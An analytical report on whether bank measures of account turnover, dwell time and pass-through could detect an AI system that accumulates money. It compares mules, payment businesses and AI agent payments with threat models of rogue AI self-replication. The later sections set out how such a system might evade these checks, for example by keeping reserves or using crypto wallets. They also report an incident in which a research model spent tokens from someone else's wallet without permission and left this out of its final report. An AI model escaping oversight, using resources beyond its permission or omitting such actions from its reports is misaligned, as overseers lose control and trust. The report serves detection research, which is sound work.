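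In a simplified example, a portfolio holds 60,000 in stocks and 40,000 in bonds, with a target of 60% stocks. If bond prices stay the same, stocks have to rise by about 13.5% before their share reaches 63%. The software then sells about 3,200 of stocks, or 3% of the portfolio, and buys bonds with the proceeds. All of that money stays with the same client.

A robo-adviser can also check a portfolio without trading it. Under U.S. Bank's *Investment Advisory Agreement*, the algorithm ordinarily runs every US trading day but trades in response to events such as a deposit, a market movement or a change in the client's goals. Betterment doesn't promise to check every portfolio every day, and its software avoids frequent small trades. In 2023, Betterment settled a case with the SEC over a feature that sells investments at a loss to reduce tax. The SEC found that the software had scanned portfolios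 every other trading day from 2016 to 2019, although some of Betterment's materials referred to daily scans.

Suppose the software sells 10% of a portfolio each year and reinvests the proceeds. Turnover is then 0.1 a year, so the mean holding time in a steady state is ten years. Turnover will be higher if the client changes strategy or uses the tax feature, but even if the software replaced the entire portfolio every year, the mean holding time would still be a year.

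If the software sells recently bought funds to claim tax losses and leaves the older ones alone, the ten-year average can hide some fast trading, as an average would for Ødegaard's shareholders. The client still doesn't look like a mule, because the money goes into another fund in the same portfolio.

Hardly anyone outside the firm can calculate these figures for a single client. Betterment combines many clients' orders and clears them together through another broker. In its cash programme, partner banks hold clients' deposits in pooled accounts under the name of Betterment's brokerage arm. If 900 clients withdraw 100 each on a day when 1,000 others deposit 100 each, a partner bank may see only a net deposit of 10,000. The client's everyday bank sees a monthly transfer to an investment firm.

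### Software that looks for spare cash

Some robo-advisers also control when money leaves the client's bank account. Wealthfront's Automated Savings Plan periodically checks a linked account and moves any cash above the client's chosen limit into savings or investments. Of the services described here, it is probably the closest to an AI system that reinvests its income immediately, though a person owns the account, sets the limit and can turn the plan off.

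Suppose a client tells the software to leave 1,000 in the account. A salary of 3,000 arrives, the software moves 2,000 into investments a day later, and the client spends the remaining 1,000 evenly over the rest of the month. The mean dwell time is:

(2,000 × 1 day + 1,000 × 15.5 days) ÷ 3,000 = 5.8 days

Turnover for the month is therefore about 5, compared with 2 for the household that spends its whole salary evenly. Within a day of payday, the account has sent out two thirds of what came in, a pass-through ratio of 0.67. A customer who pays 2,000 in rent and loan repayments on payday has the same ratio, but has given most or all of that money to a landlord and a lender, while the first customer still has the 2,000. The bank could tell them apart by looking at who received the money.

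The actual delay may be longer than the one day in this example. Wealthfront relies on other companies to supply the account data and carry out the transfers, and it doesn't guarantee their speed. A client who wants to stop a transfer has to give notice at least one full business day before it is due.

Lowering the limit makes the account look more like a conduit. If the client pays all bills with a credit card from another bank and sets the limit at zero, the software moves the whole 3,000 each month. The bank then sees a ratio of 1, a dwell time of about a day and a turnover of 30, because the customer is saving all the money that arrives in the account.

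### Payment processors and payroll agents

Trading firms, swept accounts and robo-adviser clients all keep the money they move, at least for a while. Payment processors and payroll agents are harder to distinguish from money mules, because their business is receiving other people's money and passing it on.

A payment processor collects card payments for shops and pays the shops later. Suppose one receives 1,000,000 a day, waits a day, sends 990,000 to 500 shops and moves its fee of 10,000 to its operating account. The account that receives the payments has a turnover of 1 a day and a pass-through ratio of 1. The processor's retained share is 0.01 before it pays its staff. The mule who forwards 2,850 out of 3,000 has a retained share of 0.05, so by this measure the processor is closer to a pure conduit than the mule.

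Li and colleagues' FlowScope formula, which gives higher scores to middle accounts that pass on nearly everything they receive, would also rank the processor above the mule. The processor receives 1,000,000 and pays the shops 990,000, so its score is 990,000 − 4 × 10,000, or 95% of what it received. The mule's score is 2,850 − 4 × 150, or 75% of what it received. The processor also handles far more money, which would raise its score further.

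A payroll agent takes money from employers and pays their staff. Suppose 500,000 arrives on a Wednesday. The agent pays 380,000 in wages on Friday and sends the remaining 120,000, which is tax, to the government a week after it arrived. The mean dwell time is:

(380,000 × 2 days + 120,000 × 7 days) ÷ 500,000 = 3.2 days

That equals a turnover of about 0.3 a day. The ratio for the whole week is 1. If the agent bills the employers separately for its fee, the retained share of this money is zero.

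The payroll agent holds money long enough to avoid a rule that flags funds leaving within a few hours, but a processor that pays shops immediately would trigger it. Instant payment systems make such services easier to provide, so a short dwell time is likely to become a weaker sign of crime as more lawful businesses pay out immediately.

The pattern of payments and the contracts behind them are better evidence for a bank. A payroll agent pays many of the same people on the same dates, and employers can confirm that they hired it. A processor has agreements with its shops and receives most of its money from card networks. A mule usually can't explain why a stranger sent 3,000, or gives an explanation that the sender would contradict.

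These checks establish that the processor is a real business, but not that all the money is legitimate. A fraudulent shop can sign up with an honest processor, and its takings will arrive mixed with other shops' takings. The processor's bank sees one large incoming payment and 500 outgoing ones, but it can't directly see the customers who paid each shop. The processor is better placed to find the fraud because it can see each sale and any complaints or refunds that follow.

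### How banks treat customers who are supposed to be fast

A bank can build on the peer comparison that the FFIEC describes by setting separate alert limits for each group of similar customers (segmentation). A payroll agent that empties its account every week would then be normal for its group, but one that paid out everything to three people within ten minutes would still stand out.

Outright exemptions are narrower. US rules allow banks to stop reporting large cash transactions for some established customers, including companies that regularly withdraw more than $10,000 to pay their staff in cash. The exemption applies only to that report, so a bank that suspects such a customer of laundering money still has to file a suspicious activity report.

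For sweeps, the bank can remove transfers between a customer's own accounts before it calculates the measures. Suppose the company that sweeps 200,000 a day pays 190,000 a day to suppliers and staff from its main account, which holds 1,000,000 on average. Together, the two accounts have an average balance of 1,050,000 and send 190,000 a day to outsiders. Turnover falls from 4 a day to 0.18, and the pass-through ratio falls from 1 to 0.95. A bank that runs the sweep has the instruction on file, so it knows which transfers to leave out. If the main account is at another bank, the bank calculating the measures has to rely on the customer's word or the payee's name.

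The bank can also record what it expects from an account known to move money quickly and raise an alert when activity differs. For the same company, it might accept a daily sweep of up to 300,000 to one named account. A sweep of 900,000, or one to a new account, would go to an analyst. This would be more useful than ignoring the account, because a criminal who took control of it would probably have to change the destination to steal the money.

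Segmentation can make a large difference to precision. Imagine a bank whose speed rule catches 80 mules but also flags 400 swept accounts and payment businesses and 100 other innocent customers. The precision is:

80 ÷ (80 + 400 + 100) = 14%

If the bank identifies the 400 and stops applying the rule to them, precision rises to 80 ÷ 180, or 44%. If four of the 80 mules had registered as payment companies and the bank excluded them too, precision would be almost the same, at 76 ÷ 176, or 43%. The bank could not tell from its figures that it had missed those four.

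The main weakness of sorting customers by what they say they do is that a front company can call itself a payroll agent when it opens an account and benefit from the generous limits the bank gives payroll agents. To guard against this, the bank could ask for the names of the employers the company claims to serve and check that they exist.

### The accounts side by side

The table uses the figures from the worked examples and gives turnover per day so that fast and slow accounts can share a column. For the trading program, a day means one trading session, and turnover, ratio and dwell time refer to the shares it buys and sells. The robo-adviser has two rows because its clients' cash and investments move at very different speeds. The mule is the simple case, who forwards everything after three hours and keeps no fee.

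| Account | Turnover per day | Outflow-to-inflow ratio | Mean dwell time | Where the money goes | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mule | 8 | 1 | 3 hours | Another mule, a crypto exchange or cash | 0 |
| Trading program | 78 | 1 | 5 minutes | The market, in exchange for assets of equal value | 0.25 of profits; more if costs are lower |
| Swept company account | 4 | 1 | 6 hours | The same company or group | 1 until the company spends it |
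| Robo-adviser, cash waiting for investment | 0.14 | 1 | About a week | The same client's investments | 1 |
| Robo-adviser, investments | 0.0003 | 0 if the client withdraws nothing | About 10 years | Other investments of the same client | 1 |
| Payment processor | 1 | 1 | 1 day | Shops that made the sales | 0.01 |
| Payroll agent | 0.3 | 1 over a week | 3.2 days | Employees and the tax authority | 0 |

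## What AI agents' payments look like in transaction records

Treasury sweeps and most trading programs follow rules written in advance. An AI agent is software that chooses its own steps towards a goal, and some agents can now make payments. If lawful customers use agents that make small payments at all hours, speed and regularity become weaker signs that something is wrong. Public blockchains currently provide the best evidence of what these payments look like.

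### How an agent pays

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous financial agent as software, built on a large language model, that holds money or a means of payment and makes transactions without a person approving each one. Its wallet can be a blockchain address, a balance held by a company, or permission to use someone else's payment details. A blockchain address is probably the easiest to obtain. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that cryptocurrencies let people create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification. Any software that has the address's private key can spend the money held there.

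Mao and colleagues also describe four levels of autonomy for agents, ranging from only giving advice to running a whole portfolio. Even at the highest level, people set the goals and limits. An accumulating AI would therefore be more autonomous than any level they describe.

Many agent payments use x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase started. It revives "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had long been dormant. A payment takes four steps:

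1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a set of data.
2. The site replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount, usually in the dollar stablecoin USDC, and repeats the request.
4. A company known as a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

AI agents' purchases are often tiny. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives the example of a company that charges one cent per query for web scraping, the automated copying of data from websites.

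### 136.7 million payments on Base

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136,708,672 x402 payments on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. The web request happens off the blockchain, so the record of an x402 payment looks like that of many other USDC transfers. The study counted only transfers submitted by any of 30 known facilitators.

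They then used two rules to work out which wallets belonged together. The first linked wallets funded by the same address, often in identical amounts. The second linked batches of addresses that shared an unusual ending, which is very unlikely by chance. Because an exchange also sends money to thousands of unrelated customers, a shared funder counted only if nearly all the wallets it funded belonged to a single group.

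Ling and colleagues sorted the payments into three categories. They called a payment fictitious if a wallet paid itself, or if the payment took place within a group of linked wallets that no money left. They called it internal if it went between two wallets in a linked group that some money did leave. They called the rest unattributed. The averages in the table are calculated from their totals.

| Group | Share of payments | Share of value | Average payment |
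|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% | $0.82 |
| Internal | 63.78% | 16.82% | $0.09 |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% | $0.63 |

Three wallets accounted for most of the fictitious payments. In November 2025 they sent about 27 million payments to themselves, then all stopped within two seconds. Public rankings of x402 services use the number of payments, which gives operators a reason to inflate it. Facilitators were paying the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at only about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, daily payments fell sharply, although some of the big operators were also winding down that month.

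The internal share is less certain than the fictitious one, because a company that holds wallets for many customers may also fund them all from one address. The three largest internal groups each had at least one other sign of a link. In one group, for example, 70% of the payers made their first payment on the same day. If all the groups without a second sign were independent customers, the combined fictitious and internal share would fall from 85% to 72%.

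Unattributed payments may still be manufactured. Only $187,861 of the $12.8 million in this group demonstrably reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue. The researchers also trained models on a sample of payers that seven people had labelled by hand, and the models classed 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. The researchers treat this as a rough estimate because the labellers may have had a stereotype of staged activity that real agents could also fit.

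### Why the usual signs fail

Investigators already had methods for finding staged trading on exchanges and in markets for digital art. Ling and colleagues give four reasons why most of these methods don't work on agents:

- Lawful agents are themselves automated, so frequent payments at regular intervals are normal for them.
- Many services charge a fixed price per request, so an honest agent makes long runs of tiny, identical payments.
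- Companies that provide wallets for agents often fund them all from one treasury, which is also how someone would set up a group of fake customers.
- Most payments are plain transfers, with none of the prices, spreads or order books that some of the older methods need.

The first of these reasons also applies to several of the measures banks use to detect mules. An agent that receives its budget each morning and spends it all within the hour has a short dwell time and an outflow-to-inflow ratio of 1, and its owner may have set it up to spend this way.

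Ling and colleagues argue that one test still works, checking whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's control. The test does not depend on speed, amounts or whether the payer is a person or a program. Their clearest example is a group of wallets around a service called lnpay. One address put 10,000 USDC into the group and sent either $40 or $50 to each of 337 wallets. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, worth $415,765, or about 1.3 cents each. The hub then returned $408,848, or 98.34%, to the address that had funded the wallets. The hub received more than 40 times the original 10,000 USDC, so the same money probably circulated many times.

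On its own, the hub looks much like a funnel account, or a company account that sweeps its balance to head office. Climaco's method of matching transfers would find nothing, because the incoming payments are far below its $5,000 minimum. The hub stands out only when someone checks where its customers got their money.

The remaining $6,917 left the group, so Ling and colleagues classed these payments as internal rather than fictitious. An operator can therefore avoid the stricter label by letting a few cents out. They also stopped tracing at exchanges to avoid merging unrelated customers, so money that went to an exchange and came back to the same owner by another route could pass as a payment to an outsider.

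### What a closed loop says about an accumulating AI

A closed loop is good evidence that somebody staged the payments, but it is a poor sign of an AI trying to accumulate money, because an AI can't gain money by paying itself. The lnpay group ended up with up to $6,917 less than it started with.

Suppose an AI system earns $1,000 from 50 unrelated customers and spends $950 of it on computing power from an outside company. The system controls neither the customers nor the company, so the outside-party test would leave these payments unattributed, as it would those of any small business that buys from suppliers. An AI that is accumulating resources would pass the test because its trade is real.

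The method for linking wallets may be more useful here than the test. If the system spread its money over 20 wallets and funded them from one address, an investigator could group them and add up their balances. But the method would miss wallets the system funded separately through an exchange.

### Payments at three in the morning

Ling and colleagues also measured how strongly each payer's activity varied over the day. A score of 0 means the payer is equally active at every hour, and higher scores mean its payments are concentrated in part of the day. Among payers with at least 50 payments, the median was 0.79 for customers of services in the public catalogue, 0.12 for the internal groups and 0.08 for the fictitious payers. A randomly chosen catalogue customer would have a stronger daily rhythm than a randomly chosen fictitious payer about 85% of the time.

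The time of day when an account makes payments is better evidence of whether a person is directing it than the speed of those payments. An agent that acts on its owner's requests will be inactive while the owner sleeps, even if it pays within a second of each request, whereas a system that sets its own tasks has no such reason to stop at night.

However, a flat pattern doesn't show that no person is in charge. The fictitious payers had the flattest pattern of all, and people probably set up those campaigns to climb the rankings. A nightly backup or a price monitor would also run regardless of office hours. Holding payments until morning would also be an easy way to make an automated system look human.

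The staged wallets in the study tended to last, contrary to the common suspicion of wallets that appear once and vanish. Only about 2% of payers in the fictitious and internal groups were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all payers. Half of the fictitious payers were active over a span of at least 220 days.

### How many of the payers are agents?

An x402 payer does not have to be an AI. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, notes that a simple script can go through the same steps and leave an identical record. Hodge started with $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains and removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million, about half the value.

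Hodge then applied two tests for agents. Under the looser test, a payer counted as an agent if its payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required this pattern to last for months, and required the payer to be in a public register of agents or to have paid more than one seller. Agents' payments made up 7.5% of the remaining value under the looser test and 0.6% under the stricter one.

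Both tests are based on the assumption that an agent shops around and so pays varying prices. Ling and colleagues instead expect an agent to keep using one service and pay the same amount every time. Hodge acknowledges that the tests would misclassify such an agent as a script. Neither Hodge nor Ling and colleagues have a set of known agents to check against, so the range from 0.6% to 7.5% mostly reflects how Hodge defined an agent.

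Other estimates vary just as widely. For one 30-day period, Levine, a partner at the investment firm a16z crypto, compares a reported $24 million of agent payments with about $3 million on the blockchain and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wallets that were trading with themselves.

### Who made the trade?

Agents that invest money resemble an accumulating AI more than agents that buy data do. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) surveyed more than 1,900 crypto projects labeled as AI and picked ten investment agents for closer study. Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled money, while two followed passive strategies such as earning interest and five gave advice or ran simulations.

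Four of the ten had public blockchain addresses, so anyone could look up their transactions. Even for these, the researchers couldn't verify whether software had made the trades or a person had signed them. They conclude that blockchain data shows "what an agent did, but not who or what initiated the action".

A valid signature doesn't show whether a person or a program used the private key. Outsiders can't always check an agent's settings either. For example, Eliza, one of the ten projects, runs on ElizaOS, free software for building agents that offers trading as an optional add-on. The code is public, but the settings of individual ElizaOS agents are not.

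The ten projects aren't a representative sample, and the data end in November 2025. All three authors are affiliated with Pantera Capital or Ava Labs, both crypto companies, so they would have little reason to play down what the agents could do. That makes this finding a bit more credible.

These projects also had a reason to exaggerate their autonomy, because investors were buying tokens linked to them, worth over $3 billion at their peak. An AI accumulating assets would be more likely to disguise its trades as a person's. Transaction records would do little in either case to show whether an AI was acting on its own. Niedermayer and colleagues could tell bots from humans on Ethereum with 83% accuracy, but a bot carrying out its owner's instructions may have the same timing and fee settings as one that nobody directs.

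Growth in an agent's wallet is ambiguous too. Yu and colleagues found that 11 agent treasuries still held more than $30 million in paper gains, while people who had bought the agents' tokens had lost a total of $191.7 million. The people behind the projects may have controlled all of the gains, even though the treasuries alone could make it look as if the software was building up wealth for itself.

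### Filters that remove bots

Some analysts use fixed limits to try to separate people from software. The best-known example is the stablecoin dashboard that the card company Visa runs with the data firm Allium. It shows one total for all transfers and an adjusted total that is meant to exclude bots and internal movements. The adjusted total leaves out addresses that Allium hasn't identified if they sent more than 1,000 transactions or more than $10 million in 30 days. It also counts only the largest transfer in each transaction.

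*Making sense of stablecoins* (Sheffield, 2024; updated by Visa in July 2025) gives a 30-day total of $3.9 trillion before filtering and $817.5 billion after.

The table applies the two limits to some invented addresses that Allium hasn't identified.

| Address | Payments sent in 30 days | Total value | Under the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buying data at one cent a time | 1,200 | $12 | Removed |
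| Employer paying staff | 1,200 | $3.6 million | Removed |
| Company paying for a building | 1 | $11 million | Removed |
| Mule | 10 | $30,000 | Kept |
| AI buying computing power | 30 | $300,000 | Kept |

The limits remove an employer and a property buyer, who are making the kind of real payments that Visa wants to count, but keep the mule and the AI system that spends $10,000 a day. Some real bots also make few transactions. In *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026), the number of transactions made by known addresses of one bot service on the Solana blockchain ranged from a single transaction to almost 7 million, with a median of about 1,650. The study's test period may differ from Visa's 30 days, but a limit of 1,000 would clearly miss some of these bots.

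Trading firms are the most obvious lawful businesses that the filter excludes. When Visa launched the dashboard, the stablecoin founder Nick van Eck objected to this in DL News' *Visa says tens of billions of dollars of stablecoin transactions aren't organic*. Austin Campbell of Columbia Business School replied, in effect, that whether to exclude them depends on the purpose, since a measure of payments between people should leave out institutional trading. Visa describes the filters as best guesses. They may be good enough for estimating a total, where some errors cancel out, but are less suited to an investigator assessing a single address.

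Visa also sorts transfers by use. Its "Short-Term Routing" category covers money that passes through an address or goes out and comes back within a short time. This is close to pass-through and might include the mule in the table. It could also include a company moving its own money, since Visa gives treasury sweeps as a typical example. Another category, "Store of Value", is for wallets that accumulate and hold stablecoins. An AI system that immediately spent its income on computing power wouldn't belong there, however quickly its resources were growing.

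Hodge points out that AI agents' payments are small enough to fall below almost every value limit but numerous enough to exceed almost every count limit. If a bank lowered its value limits to catch them, it would flag nearly everyone. If it relied on counts, it would mostly flag software buying data for a few cents.

### Agents inside bank accounts

Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios based on unnamed sources, that in October 2026 large US banks were detecting third-party AI agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of the customer's instructions.

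The evidence for that last claim is weak. Morgan Stanley told Mills it had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the story, and that Mills named several banks without saying that each had confirmed an incident.

Banks' restrictions on agents are better documented. JPMorgan's finance chief said on 13 October that the bank blocks some services that use customers' login details to let agents move money. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in or make transactions, though customers can still give some services read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and it wants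 a person to approve money leaving an account.

Mills doesn't say how the banks found the agents. Most of the available detail concerns logins. Charles Schwab's chief executive, quoted in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), receives a daily count of blocked agents and explained the blocking as a way to keep control over authentication. *Your Next Bank Customer Might Not Be Human* (2026), by the fraud-detection company Feedzai, advertises a product for spotting agents "at the front door". However, an industry source told Dunya News that banks typically flag and block "those transactions" when a customer has shared a password, which could involve checks on payments as well as logins. None of these reports mentions turnover, dwell time or pass-through. Banks therefore probably noticed the agents mainly by how they logged in, but no bank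 has confirmed this.

Login checks would be less useful against an accumulating AI that had its own account, because an account run by software from the first day has no history of human use to compare with. The agents in the October reports were using people's accounts, where a bank can compare the new behaviour with how the customer usually logs in. Mills also reports that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent did. Yu and colleagues had the same difficulty with public blockchain records.

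### When ordinary accounts speed up

Besides their security concerns, the banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle money to accounts that pay more interest. In 金融界's *花旗、美国银行限制AI代理访问客户账户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the restrictions, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warns that agents could automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average US current account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them around $47 billion a year, so they also have a commercial reason to keep agents out.

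If agents do get in, they will change what a normal account looks like. Take the household that receives 3,000 a month and spends 100 a day. Suppose its agent moves 2,900 into savings as soon as the salary arrives and brings back 100 each morning. The current account now holds only 50 on average, and 5,900 leaves it during the month, made up of 2,900 in savings and 3,000 in spending. Its turnover is:

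5,900 ÷ 50 = 118

Before the agent took over, turnover was 2 and the mean dwell time was 15 days. The mean dwell time is now about six hours, about the same as for a company account with a daily sweep. Yet the household buys the same things as before and earns about 5 a month in interest at a rate of 4%.

As with company sweeps, excluding transfers between the customer's own accounts brings turnover back to 2, provided the bank can recognise those transfers. Otherwise, a turnover limit based on today's households would flag this customer and every other whose agent did the same.

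## Whether an accumulating AI would stand out

A household's agent can make an ordinary account look like a conduit, but a person still owns the money and can turn the agent off. An accumulating AI would have no such person behind it. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, know of no confirmed case. Any account of how such a system would handle money therefore relies on threat models, which describe what it would need and do, tests of existing models, and arithmetic.

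### What such a system would earn and buy

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published an analysis of rogue replication, in which AI agents outside human control earn money and use it to run more copies of themselves. Its main example of income was business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager to redirect a company's payment. An account that received this money would in effect be a mule account, and the bank's existing measures would apply much as they do to human fraudsters. Lawful income would be harder to detect because there would be no victim to report it.

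Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, discuss AI systems that keep themselves running by earning and spending money without continuing human participation. Such a system might do freelance work, publish articles or trade. It becomes self-funding when:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could generate over five million tokens (fragments of words) a day, which would cost about $75. Qu and colleagues mention systems that run for about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day. One agent they describe earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That would cover a week's running costs at $24 a day ($168) but not at $75 a day ($525).

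Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They cite a test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects, but that result dates from 2025 and is probably a poor guide to what agents can earn now.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), run copies on new machines, keep access to those machines, and find the money or computing power this requires. The best of the seven models had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models were good at renting suitable machines and sending cryptocurrency, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but they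 failed completely at a simulated bank identity check.

These were separate tasks, many with simulated services, so they don't show whether a model could do everything in sequence. The institute also expected models to do much better on the identity check as image generation improved. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from the third quarter of 2025, when models still did best at obtaining computing power and money and struggled to set up copies and keep them running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports actual self-replication, but notes that a rogue frontier system would also need its own weights and perhaps much more hardware.

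An accumulating AI might therefore have a cryptocurrency wallet before a bank account, as Qu and colleagues also expect. The bank account, which banks are best equipped to monitor, may be the last account it obtains.

### The argument in five premises

The case for using turnover, dwell time and pass-through to find an accumulating AI depends on five premises:

1. The system reinvests its income almost at once.
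2. This produces extreme values on an account that somebody monitors.
3. Such values are rare among similar customers.
4. Information about ownership, destination and stated business separates the system from the lawful customers who have similar values.
5. The remaining alerts are few enough for people to check.

The argument holds only if all five are true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three.

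### Would it reinvest at once?

Money left in a current account buys no computing power and earns almost nothing. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, point out that money helps with nearly any goal, so an AI system might seek it even if nobody told it to. Qu and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent pays its running costs out of income and, once it has enough capital, rents servers for another copy of itself.

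How much a delay costs depends on the investment cycle, which is the time between spending money and getting it back with a return. Suppose every cycle multiplies the money by the same factor. Waiting before each new cycle doesn't change the factor but makes the cycle longer, so:

share of growth rate lost = waiting time ÷ (cycle length + waiting time)

| Wait before reinvesting | 1-day cycle | 7-day cycle | 30-day cycle |
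|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 50% | 12.5% | 3% |
| 7 days | 88% | 50% | 19% |

If 1,000 earns 10% every 30 days, it grows to about 3,138 in 360 days. With an idle day before each cycle, it grows to about 3,025. The difference is much larger on a one-day cycle. At 1% a day, 1,000 becomes 1,348 after 30 days, but only 1,161 if the money sits idle every other day.

A trading program can complete a cycle in minutes, while a system that does freelance work and waits for clients to pay takes weeks. The freelance system would lose very little by moving its money once a day, or even once a week.

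Transfer fees are another reason to wait. Suppose the system earns 20,000 a month, or about 667 a day, and can invest it at 10% a month, which is about 0.32% a day. If each transfer costs a fixed fee, the interval that loses the least money is:

best interval = √(2 × fee ÷ (daily income × daily growth rate))

The best interval between reinvestments is about two days with a $5 fee and a little over two hours with a one-cent fee. Cheap payments therefore make fast reinvestment more likely, and stablecoin payments can be very cheap.

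Qu and colleagues also expect agents to keep reserves, because income varies and some jobs fail. To pay for another copy, an agent first has to save the money. Keeping reserves or saving for a copy would leave money in the account for days or weeks, as a cautious human owner might.

Reinvestment within a few days seems likely, because an automatic transfer takes no effort and idle money has some cost. Reinvestment within the hour is much less certain, except for systems with very short cycles. A system trying to avoid attention could also change its behaviour, which would weaken every step of the argument.

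### What the bank would see

Suppose an AI system does reinvest quickly. Over 30 days, its customers make ten payments of 2,000 into a bank account. An hour after each payment arrives, the system sends 400 to a computing provider and 1,600 to a broker. In total, the account receives 20,000, of which 4,000 is spent on computing and 16,000 is invested. The table compares this account with that of the mule who forwards 3,000 ten times, and with the AI system's total holdings.

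| Over the first 30 days | Mule's account | AI's bank account | Everything the AI holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Money out | 30,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Average balance | 125 | 28 | About 8,000 |
| Turnover | 240 | 720 | About 0.5 |
| Outflow-to-inflow ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Share still held at the end | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the single-account view, the AI looks like a faster version of the mule. In the whole-owner view, it has kept 80% of its income, like a growing firm with low costs. Its turnover falls as its wealth grows, so someone who added up all its assets and looked for high turnover would find it less and less suspicious. In the twelfth month, if its monthly income stayed the same and it had no investment gains, it would hold about 184,000 on average and have a turnover of about 0.02.

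The whole-owner view would also not reveal accumulation if the system spent the 16,000 on rented computing instead of investments. The system would use up everything it bought, so its retained share would be zero, like the mule's, even though it was running more copies and earning more each month. At 10% growth a month, an income of 20,000 would reach about 57,000 by the twelfth month. An investigator would have to follow income over several months to detect this kind of accumulation.

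The bank account's figures are also fragile. A reserve of 4,000, enough for a month's computing, would reduce turnover from 720 to about 5. Dwell time under last in, first out would still be an hour, and the outflow-to-inflow ratio would still be 1 once the reserve was in place. Climaco's payment-matching method would produce no matches with or without the reserve, because 1,600 is too far from 2,000 and both amounts are below its minimum.

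No single payment in this example is unusual. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) makes the same point about mules, whose pass-through shows up only in how transactions, accounts or time periods relate. A monitor therefore needs to see the income and the spending together. If customers pay into a crypto wallet and the system buys computing from the same wallet, no bank sees either payment. The blockchain record may be public, but possibly no one is checking it.

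Some of the spending might not appear as a payment. Bollinger and colleagues warn against assuming that a rogue system would pay for its computing power, since it might take or misuse someone else's. They also found little research on agents' financial activity and call for more.

In one incident, an AI model spent money without permission and had no account of its own to monitor. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model needed tokens to test a trading app on a practice version of Ethereum. It had no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens, but it found someone else's wallet and used it to pay the fees. Its final report didn't mention the spending, which OpenAI discovered only on 25 September, in an audit of earlier runs.

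The tokens had little real value, and the model used them to finish its task, so this wasn't accumulation. There was also no income to compare with the spending. OpenAI found out from its own records of the model's actions, and measuring turnover would not have helped.

The extreme values would probably appear if the system received and spent its income through one bank account and kept only a small reserve. Threat models often describe a system that uses cryptocurrency, so the assumption that it would use a bank account is the weakest part of the argument as it applies to banks.

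### How rare the pattern is

A new personal account would stand out if it received 20,000 in a month and sent all of it to a broker and a computing provider within an hour of receiving it, because most people spend some of their income on food and housing. A new small business with the same pattern would also stand out, because it would normally pay wages, tax or its owner. A declared trading firm that moves money between brokers all day would stand out much less.

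The next table shows how much this affects the value of an alert. It assumes that the measures flag 90% of accumulating AIs and uses invented shares of innocent customers.

| Type of account | Innocent customers with the same pattern | How much an alert multiplies the odds of an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 0.1% | 900 |
| New small business | 0.5% | 180 |
| Declared trading firm | 30% | 3 |

The last column is 90% divided by the share of innocent customers. An alert on a personal account is 300 times as informative as one on a trading firm. But even multiplying the odds by 900 may not be enough if accumulating AIs are extremely rare.

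The pattern is also likely to become more common. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes firms and funds that increasingly manage money across banks, exchanges and blockchains. This work includes moving idle balances and paying suppliers, and agents can automate part of it. If agents produced the same pattern for another 1% of personal customers, the share showing it would rise from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the multiplier would drop from 900 to about 80.

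A bank might flag whatever looks unusual instead of choosing a pattern in advance. A security engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said of similar attempts to detect odd behaviour on servers and in browsers, "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written rules for known threats worked better, but there is no known case of an accumulating AI to base a rule on.

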